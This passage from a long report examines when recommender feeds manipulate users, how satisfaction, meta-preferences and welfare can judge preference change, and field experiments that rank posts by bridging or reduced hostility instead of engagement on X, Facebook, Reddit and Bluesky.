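| Division of audiences across a whole platform | Simulation by Pisani and colleagues | Lower with a chronological feed in every full-coverage simulation | Low |
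| Changes in what creators post | No direct test in these experiments | Unknown | Low |

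## When influence on users is wrong

A platform has to justify how it orders its feed, even though any order will influence what users see and do. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better, argue that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so putting the salad there on purpose can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a packed subway car. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

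### The argument from autonomy

Critics who say that recommender systems wrong their users usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. The system changes what people want.
2. They neither notice the change nor consent to it.
3. The change serves someone else's interest.
4. The system therefore violates their autonomy, meaning their capacity to live by decisions and values that are their own.

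*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), an influential paper, defines manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power", and argues that information technology makes manipulation easier and potentially more damaging.

#### Changing what people want

The evidence that real feeds change what people want is patchy. In one experiment, X's algorithm changed users' opinions on current issues, but the experiments on Facebook's feed detected no change in political attitudes. The live tests of long-horizon policies measured engagement rather than tastes.

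Feeds may change people, but so do friends and teachers. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) points out that people choose books, restaurants, careers and even partners on others' advice, and thinks a feed can sometimes help in a similar way. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If the suggestions helped House discover something true, they made her better able to run her own life.

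This kind of help can also go wrong. In one of Brown's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslims, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. The system may have recommended the posts only because of her neighbourhood. The feed didn't give her the reason for its recommendations, which a friend could have done.

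#### Noticing and consenting

Most people who use a feed know that a system selects the posts, but fewer know what it selects for. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Dokoupil and Peska, who found that users' ideas of a recommender's goals differ substantially from what it optimises. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that people may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. They find no general answer to which of these kinds of ignorance makes an influence covert.

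The lack of consent is harder for platforms to justify. Someone who accepts an app's terms has agreed to see recommendations, but hardly to have their tastes changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) suggests that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user could ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. Platforms probably can't predict this for a single video, and people would soon tire of the questions. Asking users to consent to a direction of change is more practical. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a recommender to influence them to learn more mathematics. That user has agreed to the change without needing to know how the ranker produces it.

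#### Serving someone else's interest

A conflict of interest is a good reason to examine an influence closely, but it doesn't settle whether the influence is wrong. Platforms funded by advertising gain when people stay longer, but a piano teacher also gains when a pupil comes to love the piano, and nobody thinks this wrongs the pupil. An influence can also be wrong when it benefits the person influenced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

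#### From influence to lost autonomy

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs more argument. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices. She adds that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since it is common in courtship. Defenders of the argument can reply that people who act on false beliefs or under pressure are less able to reach their chosen goals, and so lose some autonomy even though they make their own choices.

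*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so researchers should test for a loss of autonomy instead of inferring it. Such tests require a way to measure autonomy. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) observes that several ethical frameworks for AI require respect for autonomy but don't define it formally. Varshney proposes a definition based on self-determination theory, a branch of psychology that treats autonomy as an innate need and measures it experimentally.

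Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their own smartphone use. Although they weren't paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. People content with their habits would have had little reason to do this. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking, as opposed to notifications, messages from friends or boredom.

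Under the argument from autonomy as it stands, a friend who likes having company at concerts would also be doing something wrong if their love of jazz influenced someone's taste without that person noticing. To distinguish that friend from a harmful feed, we have to look at how each influences people.

### Manipulation in three cases

Suppose a music service makes one in ten songs on a rock fan's playlist jazz, without telling him. After a few months, he starts looking for jazz himself.

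When a man with insomnia opens a video app at 3 a.m., he watches longest if it shows him worrying stories about health, so its ranker shows him more of them at that hour.

An online shop lists its own brand of batteries first, without a label, above a rival's that are cheaper and just as good.

The video feed can tailor its recommendations to the man's insomnia without having a record of it. Brown notes that in 2018, Black Netflix users reported that the film recommendations they got seemed tailored to their race, although Netflix said it didn't ask users for their race. Patterns in what people watched may have been enough to produce those recommendations.

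The table applies four accounts of manipulation to these cases.

| Is it manipulation if manipulation is... | Music service | Feed at 3 a.m. | Shop's own brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden influence? | Yes, unless the service announces the jazz | Yes, unless he has worked out what it does | Yes, until the shop adds a label |
| influence that bypasses reason? | No, he hears the music and judges it | Partly, though he still decides to watch | Partly, though shoppers can compare |
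| exploiting a weakness? | No | Yes | Only if trusting the first result is a weakness |
| indifference to the person's reasons? | Depends on why the service chose jazz | Yes | Yes, if the shop would list it first regardless |

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that people can be manipulated even when they see it happening. In Klenk's example, Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her and still comes away more resentful of the media and the left. Defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it easy to distinguish from honest persuasion and open coercion, but it also implies that manipulation ends whenever someone like Marianne sees through it. The natural remedy would then be to educate users instead of restraining manipulators, even though knowing what a feed does may not protect users from its effects.

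The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to define precisely. A strict reading covers little beyond the popular image of subliminal advertising, while a loose one that includes any non-rational influence also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview, which don't seem manipulative.

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition probably comes closest to most people's reactions to the three cases, but it leaves open what counts as a weakness. Shoppers who choose the first battery on the list, for example, may have sensibly decided that comparing forty kinds isn't worth their time.

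Klenk proposes that manipulators try to make someone do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. (Klenk first called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers.) On this view, two identical playlists can differ morally. An editor might add jazz tracks with piano playing like that of the listener's favourite bands, to help the listener hear what is good about jazz. A ranker might add the same tracks because they reduce cancellations, regardless of whether they show the listener any reason to like jazz.

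By that standard, almost any feed ranked purely by predicted engagement is manipulative. Klenk can accept this because the account doesn't make manipulation wrong by definition. Parents, for example, often have good reason to manipulate small children. But a platform would then need some other way to tell which of its manipulations are wrong.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people can skip defining manipulation and ask whether the feature that prompted the charge is a problem. The shop's list creates a false impression that the first product is the best, and an honest label would mostly correct it. A label would do little for the man with insomnia, because the feed profits from a state he wants to escape. The music service should tell the listener what it is doing and let them stop it, but it's hard to find much else wrong with it.

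### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Perhaps nobody at the video company decided to keep the man awake. Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, and a ranker doesn't have intentions in the way a person does. One could conclude either that feeds can't manipulate or that manipulation doesn't require an intention. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, takes the second view and calls the algorithm itself the manipulator.

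Carroll and colleagues look for a measurable kind of intent. They say a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. One test they discuss is whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, engineers could simulate users with insomnia who close the app when they see a health story, retrain the ranker on them, and check whether it stops showing those stories. If it does, the original ranker was showing them because of their effect on viewing time. This test would distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident of exploration. But almost any ranker trained on viewing time would pass, so intent in this sense is very different from what people usually mean by the word.

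The company's state of mind matters more for blame. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by aiming to get them to do something while being reckless about how. A company that trains a ranker to maximise viewing time and never checks how the ranker does so fits that description fairly well. If its staff notice the 3 a.m. pattern and leave it alone because it is profitable, the company comes close to meeting even a strict requirement that manipulation be intentional. Carroll and colleagues also insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

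### Why satisfied users don't settle the question

Users' satisfaction with their feeds can't show that a recommender changed them for the better, because the changes helped produce the satisfaction. Suppose identical twins join rival video apps. One app turns its twin into a chess enthusiast, and the other gets its twin hooked on celebrity divorces. After a year, both twins rate their feeds 9 out of 10, and neither would swap. The ratings show that the feeds suit the twins as they are now. Each company can therefore say it gives its user what he wants, but it could have said so whatever interest it had promoted.

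In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field's basic justification for recommender systems is "severely undertheorized and defective". The justification is that these systems benefit users by estimating their preferences and using them to find good items, with benefit measured by how well those preferences are satisfied. According to Khosrowi and Beck, researchers have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and they rely on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

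Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that an observer can't reliably infer people's preferences from their actions, although the usual account assumes that choices reveal preferences. A smoker who lights a cigarette may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

It also assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer, which can fail if the preference rests on a mistake. The feedback loop weakens both assumptions, because the system helps create the choices it then treats as evidence. Khosrowi and Beck criticize most research, but not all of it. The work on safe shifts described earlier at least states whose preferences count and why that choice is debatable.

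### Four standards for judging a change

#### Earlier preferences

One standard judges the new feed by what the user wanted before, which can trap people in tastes they would have outgrown. It gives no value to the rock fan's new love of jazz. Carroll and colleagues mention a news recommender that keeps someone informed and so changes what that person believes. A large departure from earlier preferences is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anything went wrong.

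#### Preferences without the system

Another standard compares users with the people they would have become without the recommender. The comparison depends on what they would have had instead. Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform as possible alternatives. The choice matters because the rock fan might have discovered jazz on a competitor's service but not with only his own records to play.

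Preferences that form elsewhere aren't necessarily better, either. If a user would have become more partisan by watching cable television, a feed that makes her equally partisan passes this test. We need the comparison to find out what the recommender caused, but it can't show whether the effect was good.

#### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that designers need to know people's meta-preferences, their term for what people want to want. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so if a cooking app changed this, the change would be welcome. People also care how their preferences change. Someone who would happily learn to like mushrooms by tasting them might object to a hidden campaign with the same result.

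This standard separates the cases well. The rock fan may be glad to have found jazz, while the man with insomnia probably wishes he didn't watch health stories at 3 a.m. Meta-preferences are also more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. Later approval has the same weakness as the twins' ratings, so what people say beforehand should count for more. Platforms also need to respond when people change their minds. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, the effort users must make to show a recommender that their preferences in some category have changed. A high barrier would make it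 hard for someone who no longer likes thrillers to stop getting them.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones. A platform also has a financial reason to ignore a user who says they want to spend only ten minutes a day on it. And many people have no view about their own taste in videos until somebody asks.

#### Welfare apart from preference

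The last standard is how well people's lives are going, including how well they sleep, whether they are depressed and how much they know. A feed can make someone enjoy staying up, but they will still need more than five hours of sleep. But people disagree about which goods matter and how much. A student, for example, may knowingly give up sleep for a month to watch the World Cup.

For adults, the most weight should probably go to their meta-preferences, meaning what they said before a change about how they wanted their preferences to change. This standard allows welcome changes without letting the system justify a change by the approval that the change itself produced. Measures of welfare are a useful check on these meta-preferences, especially for goods such as sleep that nearly everyone needs.

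### Scale and uneven harm

Field experiments mostly find small average effects, but a small average can include serious harm to some users. Suppose a new ranking reduces the sleep of 100 million users by an average of one minute a night, or about 190 years in total. If everyone loses one minute, that total exaggerates the problem, because losing a minute does nobody much harm. But if one user in a hundred loses 100 minutes and the rest lose none, the average is the same and a million people have a serious problem. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases from the average alone, and they could miss rare cases of radicalisation for the same reason.

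Benefits to the majority don't automatically make up for harm like this. If the ranking also gave each of the other 99 million users two minutes of amusement, the total minutes gained would be nearly twice the minutes lost. But the million people who couldn't sleep could fairly ask why they should suffer for other people's entertainment.

Harm is likely to be uneven because a ranker finds whatever each person responds to, and people in difficulty may be easier to influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that financial, social or emotional desperation can make people especially vulnerable to manipulative pressure. Brown and Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Advertisers could use this information to reach them at those moments, though the passage Brown quotes is about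 what Facebook could detect and doesn't establish that anyone used it this way.

The standards for judging preference change are harder to apply to children. A twelve-year-old has fewer settled preferences to compare new ones with and less experience to base meta-preferences on, so welfare has to count for more. A child's consent also counts for less, which is one reason some laws set special rules for minors. Parents may sometimes influence small children without giving reasons, but unlike a ranker trained on viewing time, they know the child and have to live with the result.

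Scale also gives one operator unusual power. If a thousand booksellers each recommend what they like, their mistakes partly cancel out, and a reader who distrusts one can go to another. A mistake in a dominant platform's ranking pushes many people in the same direction. Moving half a percent of voters could decide a close election, even if few voters noticed the influence. Carroll and colleagues add that if people rely on a recommender for their options, as they may with a search engine, an operator that hides results to suit its own goals could be said to have coercive power over them.

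A platform with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs a better justification for a small influence on each user than a bookseller does. It should also have to check whether it influences some groups more than the average user.

### The charge of paternalism

People who propose ranking by something other than engagement are often accused of paternalism, that is, of wanting to override people's choices for their own good. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, a book on manipulative selling by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She argued that they suspected manipulation because they considered consumers' choices irrational, and she saw in this "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" and of a lower social class than the two economists. Critics of feeds should take the warning seriously, because they may mistake their own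 dislike of celebrity gossip for evidence that someone who spends an evening on it has been manipulated.

The charge is weaker when used to defend engagement ranking, because it doesn't simply carry out users' choices. Engineers decided which actions to predict and how much weight to give each one. If they change those weights, they don't take away a decision that users had been making.

It also matters who sets the goal. If the man with insomnia asks the app to stop showing him health stories after midnight, the company is carrying out his decision when it hides them. If it hides them from every adult without asking, it is acting paternalistically, though perhaps with good reason.

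Influencing users secretly is harder to defend than doing it openly, even when the aim is to help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a man who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have acted rightly on the whole, but an honest way of helping would have been better. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that even a manipulator who serves someone's own goal imposes it on them, instead of leaving them free to decide whether and how to pursue it. A platform that secretly demoted gossip to improve its users would also be imposing a goal on them, and it would have a weaker excuse than the man in the example because much less is at stake.

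Influence meant to help users can also have the opposite effect. The Chinese video company's celebrity sleep reminders increased people's late-night use. If users had chosen the reminders themselves, they could at least have switched them off when they didn't help.

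## Ranking for goals other than engagement

A feed that follows people's stated preferences can still be divisive, as the audit of Twitter's feed showed. Some researchers have instead ranked posts by qualities they consider good for users or for society, such as courtesy towards political opponents. To do this, they define the quality, build a rater that scores posts for it, check its scores against human judgement, and decide how much weight to give those scores relative to predicted engagement.

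### Building and checking a rater

A rater is a model that estimates how strongly a post shows the chosen quality. In their experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues looked for posts that would turn people against the other party. They used eight attitudes from earlier research, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A large language model checked each political post for all eight, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. In earlier tests, the model had agreed with trained human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

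A rater can also be a smaller model trained on human ratings. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained one on 11,973 online comments to detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and personal stories, as well as insults and moral outrage. In tests, the model scored a random comment with a given quality above a random comment without it 86% to 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Good test scores can be misleading. Jigsaw's classifier for nuance scored 0.88, slightly higher than its classifier for curiosity. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a large experiment that used these classifiers, dropped the nuance classifier because it mostly measured comment length. A classifier could score well on the test just by measuring length if nearly all the comments people had labelled nuanced were long. The experiment also dropped the detectors for profanity and flirtation because they flagged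 too many constructive comments.

Raters have to be fast as well. The team's servers had half a second to return a feed, so two of its rankings used large language models only to rate a stock of posts in advance. A smaller model then selected which posts in the live feed to replace.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that it predicts people on opposing sides will value. A simple version predicts approval on each side separately and uses the lower prediction as the post's score. The table compares this formula with two others, using invented numbers.

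| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower figure | Balance (lower ÷ higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a conservative senator | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Report on hospital waiting times | 30% | 25% | 27.5% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Notice about library opening hours | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1.00 |

If the two sides are equally large, a ranker that counts likes puts the joke first. Scoring each post by the lower of the two sides' figures puts the hospital report first, although fewer people would like it. A formula that rewards only balance puts the library notice first, even though hardly anyone on either side cares about it.

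A platform would probably want to combine bridging with engagement. It could use this formula, where λ (lambda) is the weight on bridging:

score = (1 − λ) × average approval + λ × lower figure

At λ = 0.2, the joke scores 31 and the report 27, so the joke still comes first. The order changes only when λ exceeds one third. A company could therefore add bridging to its ranking, and truthfully say so, without changing what most people see at the top.

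Bridging can also push down posts that matter a great deal to one group. Evidence that the police ignore complaints from a particular neighbourhood may rank low because people elsewhere aren't interested. Agreement isn't always a good goal, either. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, whose experiment appears below, give the example of a society trying to predict how far the sea will rise, where everyone could agree and still be wrong.

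### Moving hostile posts down on X

In a 2025 *Science* paper, Piccardi and colleagues tested the simpler idea of showing people fewer hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X for ten days with a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feed. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

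Hostile posts had made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw. The first change cut exposure to them by 91 percent, and the second raised it by 23 percent. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79).

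Each interval barely excludes zero, but the two results support each other because they go in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts affect people. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling. The survey the day after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions, and nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that day.

The researchers found no significant effect on engagement. However, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent. If those differences are real, the change reduced likes by about a sixth and reposts by more than a third. The experiment was too small to distinguish losses of that size from chance, so it gives a platform little assurance that the change would not reduce engagement.

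### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, released in March 2026, tested more rankings on more people for longer. Its organisers chose three rankings through a competition and added two that used Jigsaw's classifiers and were partly funded by Jigsaw. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of Americans in five treatment groups and left the control group's feeds unchanged. The main sample contained 9,386 people.

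The table shows the effect of each ranking. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
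| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
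| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets rated as reliable | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

For example, a post about Texas producing more solar energy than California would count as challenging a stereotype.

Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The researchers compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the drop would undo about two and a half years of that rise. The thermometer result alone is significant only at the 10 percent level.

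The paper compares this result with the 2.1 degrees from the experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, about half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

Users' reports of their experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers had asked whether people had recently learned something useful or made a meaningful connection on each platform, and whether they had seen anything that affected them badly or was bad for the world. They detected no change in well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. They also detected no change in news knowledge, even with the ranking that added news.

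The statistical evidence is stronger for the decline in user experience than for the fall in polarization. The researchers preregistered ten primary outcomes. Even if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 40 percent of the time. After a strict correction for ten tests, the decline in experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarization would not. But four of the five rankings were designed specifically to reduce polarization, and the experiment on X found an effect in the same direction, so the fall in polarization is probably real but very small.

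#### What the pooled result hides

The researchers had planned to combine the results from the five rankings, which gave them a better chance of detecting a small effect. The combined result shows whether rankings designed by researchers can reduce polarization at all, but no platform would deploy an average of five rankings. The evidence on each ranking is weaker, and the experiment was too small to show which worked best.

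The combined result is weak evidence about bridging. Diverse Approval is the closest of the five rankings to the textbook method, since it scored posts by the lower of two predicted ratings. It reduced time on X and had no significant effect on polarization. Add News, which had the largest estimated effect on polarization, isn't a bridging ranking. The most promising of the five may be the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, because it reduced polarization without a significant decline in user experience.

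The combined figures for time spent also need care, because they may not describe all five rankings. The paper reports a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.32 on X. These almost exactly match its figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X.

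#### Who stayed, and on which devices

Recruiters screened more than 250,000 people. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The treatment and control groups dropped out at similar rates, which makes comparing them fairer. But those who stayed had let researchers record their feeds for months in return for about $10, and may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond.

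The extension worked only on computers, where participants had to do at least 30 percent of their social media use. Their phones kept showing the usual feeds, which probably made the effects on polarization smaller than they would be if a platform changed its ranking everywhere. The results on time spent are also less certain, since someone who spent longer on X on a computer may have used it less on their phone.

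### Limiting extreme users on Bluesky

Browser extensions can only rearrange or supplement what a platform sends. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build whole feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could write the ranking algorithms themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes their experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

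The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also led people to think that others in their network disliked the opposing party more, but it didn't change how they posted, liked or shared.

The new ranking showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one did. After the election, people with the new ranking also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed did. These results are encouraging, but a chronological feed also reduced such content, and the main comparisons don't establish that the new ranking is better than showing the newest posts first. Bluesky's users also lean left, and a commercial platform would look at time spent or revenue, which enjoyment doesn't measure.

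The researchers' institutions describe the ranking differently. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out the influence of different users. But Northwestern University says that the algorithm demoted very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. If so, the ranking did depend on content, and somebody had to decide what counted as toxic.

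### Agreement and accuracy

A calmer feed could still leave people with false beliefs. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), from the human-computer interaction conference CHI, describes an experiment that measured agreement and accuracy separately. The figures here come from an earlier version (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024).

First, about 500 Americans voted on short posts arguing for or against six claims. Then about 1,000 others gave their opinion on each claim before and after reading three of the posts. Three claims were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that the researchers could check later, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

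The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways: at random, by total votes from everyone, by upvotes from people who shared the reader's politics (personalised engagement), by how evenly liberals and conservatives upvoted them (bridging), or by "intelligence-based" ranking. This last method was meant to expose readers to inconvenient facts by favouring posts that the other side liked and their own side tended to pass over.

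To compare the methods, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants and calculated how often a group with one method did better than a group with another. A figure above 50 percent means that the method at the top of the column did better in most comparisons.

| Compared with | Bridging: more agreement on opinions | Intelligence-based: more accurate group predictions |
|---|---|---|
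| Random choice | 35% | 67% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| The other new method | 33% | 57% |

The paper calls this partial support for both new methods, which is generous for bridging. The researchers had decided in advance that beating any one of the other four methods would count as partial support. If all five had the same effect, bridging would pass that test about four times in five, because it would only have to avoid coming last. In this experiment it produced less agreement than choosing posts at random, perhaps partly because the formula rewarded balance. Rewarding balance can favour posts that few people on either side like, as with the library notice.

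Participants gave the feeds ranked for personalised engagement the most upvotes and rated their posts as the most insightful, yet they ended up with less agreement and less accurate beliefs than people with any other feed. Participants rated the posts in feeds ranked by everyone's votes as the least civil, but those feeds produced the most accurate group predictions. So a ranking can improve one quality while making another worse, and some of the problems with ranking for engagement may come from personalising it.

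However, the accuracy results are based on only three predictions, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that the effects varied a great deal between topics. The thousands of repeated groups also came from only about 200 people per method, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Who chooses the quality, and whom the rater gets wrong

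Because different goals conflict, whoever picks the goal has power over what people read. In the experiment on X, one of the eight attitudes was support for undemocratic candidates. To apply that, a rater has to judge which candidates are undemocratic, and voters disagree about this. The ranking that added news relied on reliability ratings from NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two organisations that assess news outlets. Someone also had to decide where the political centre was, because the ranking drew a quarter of its posts from the left, a quarter from the right and half from the centre.

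Bridging doesn't fully avoid this problem, because users make the judgement but designers still choose the sides. A formula based on Republicans and Democrats does nothing to bridge a conflict between tenants and landlords. Using a language model to predict what each party would value, instead of asking its members, may also reproduce stereotypes. Diverse Approval used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate posts from 1 to 5 for the average Republican and the average Democrat, and didn't systematically check those ratings with real members of either party.

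A rater can also be accurate overall but unfair to one political side. Suppose it rates 500 political posts from the left and 500 from the right, and 50 in each group are hostile. It catches 45 of the hostile posts in each group, but it wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless posts from the left and 8 percent of those from the right, perhaps because its training data contained less right-wing slang. It therefore demotes nine harmless posts from the left and 36 from the right. Its overall accuracy is 94.5 percent, so a company that published only that figure would hide the difference.

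Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in how the new feed affected Democrats and Republicans. This is reassuring about the effects on readers, but it doesn't establish that the rater rated posts from both parties equally well. To test that, researchers would need to have people from both parties label a sample of posts, then compare the rater's mistakes on each party's posts.

### How creators might respond

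If a large platform adopted one of these rankings, creators would adapt to it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that this would increase the benefits, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively.

They would also have a reason to imitate whatever the rater rewards. If the team had kept the nuance classifier, people could have raised their scores by padding their comments with extra words. A rater that rewards personal stories may encourage people to invent them, and a language model can now write an insult in compassionate language. Bridging based on real votes should be harder to exploit, because a creator needs approval from people who usually disagree with each other, but someone could still set up fake accounts on both sides. A platform would therefore have to keep checking its rater on new posts, since the rater may stop working well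 once creators know about it.

### Would a platform adopt it?

The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is true of X in some of the team's tests. The reported gain in time spent on X was about 11 percent, but Diverse Approval reduced time there by about 17 percent. On Facebook, the reported loss of 0.37 minutes a day is about 7 percent of the time participants spent there on their computers. That is a large loss in an industry where Kuaishou reported a 0.54 percent gain in viewing time as a success.

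These rankings were first attempts, and the team says it had no real chance to test them on users and improve them. A company could probably do better. It could also try smaller weights, which the experiments didn't explore, and measure how much polarization falls for each percent of engagement it gives up. Facebook's and YouTube's long tests, described earlier, suggest that some quality measures reduce use at first and increase it later. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady's view that the focus on short-term engagement is starting to bring diminishing returns.

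Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, a researcher on the belief experiment, told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that a better algorithm has little value if users leave the platform. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that his team nevertheless suggests regulation may be necessary, because companies may hesitate to adopt rankings that threaten their business.

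The documented uses of bridging are mostly outside the main feed. X uses it in Community Notes, where users write corrections or context for posts and a note needs approval from people who usually disagree. Polis, a tool for public consultations, uses a similar method to find statements that different groups support. A leaked document shows that Meta once used it as one signal for ranking comments. Each of these tasks is narrow, and a short delay or a duller result does the platform little harm.

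Members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software for running such rankings on Bluesky and related apps. Users of these apps can choose feeds made by other people, so the team doesn't have to persuade a company to change its default feed.

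## User control over the feed

Some people steer their feeds even when the app gives them no tool for it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. One respondent gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Another keeps several YouTube accounts so that links from a friend don't affect their recommendations. About 47 percent of respondents described trying to influence their algorithm or hide things from it, 28 percent did not, and the other answers were unclear. The 47 percent is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely.

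An experiment in the same study provides better evidence. The researchers built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the system would now rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second group 6.4, although the player chose songs at random for everyone. The researchers had also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped more songs within five seconds.

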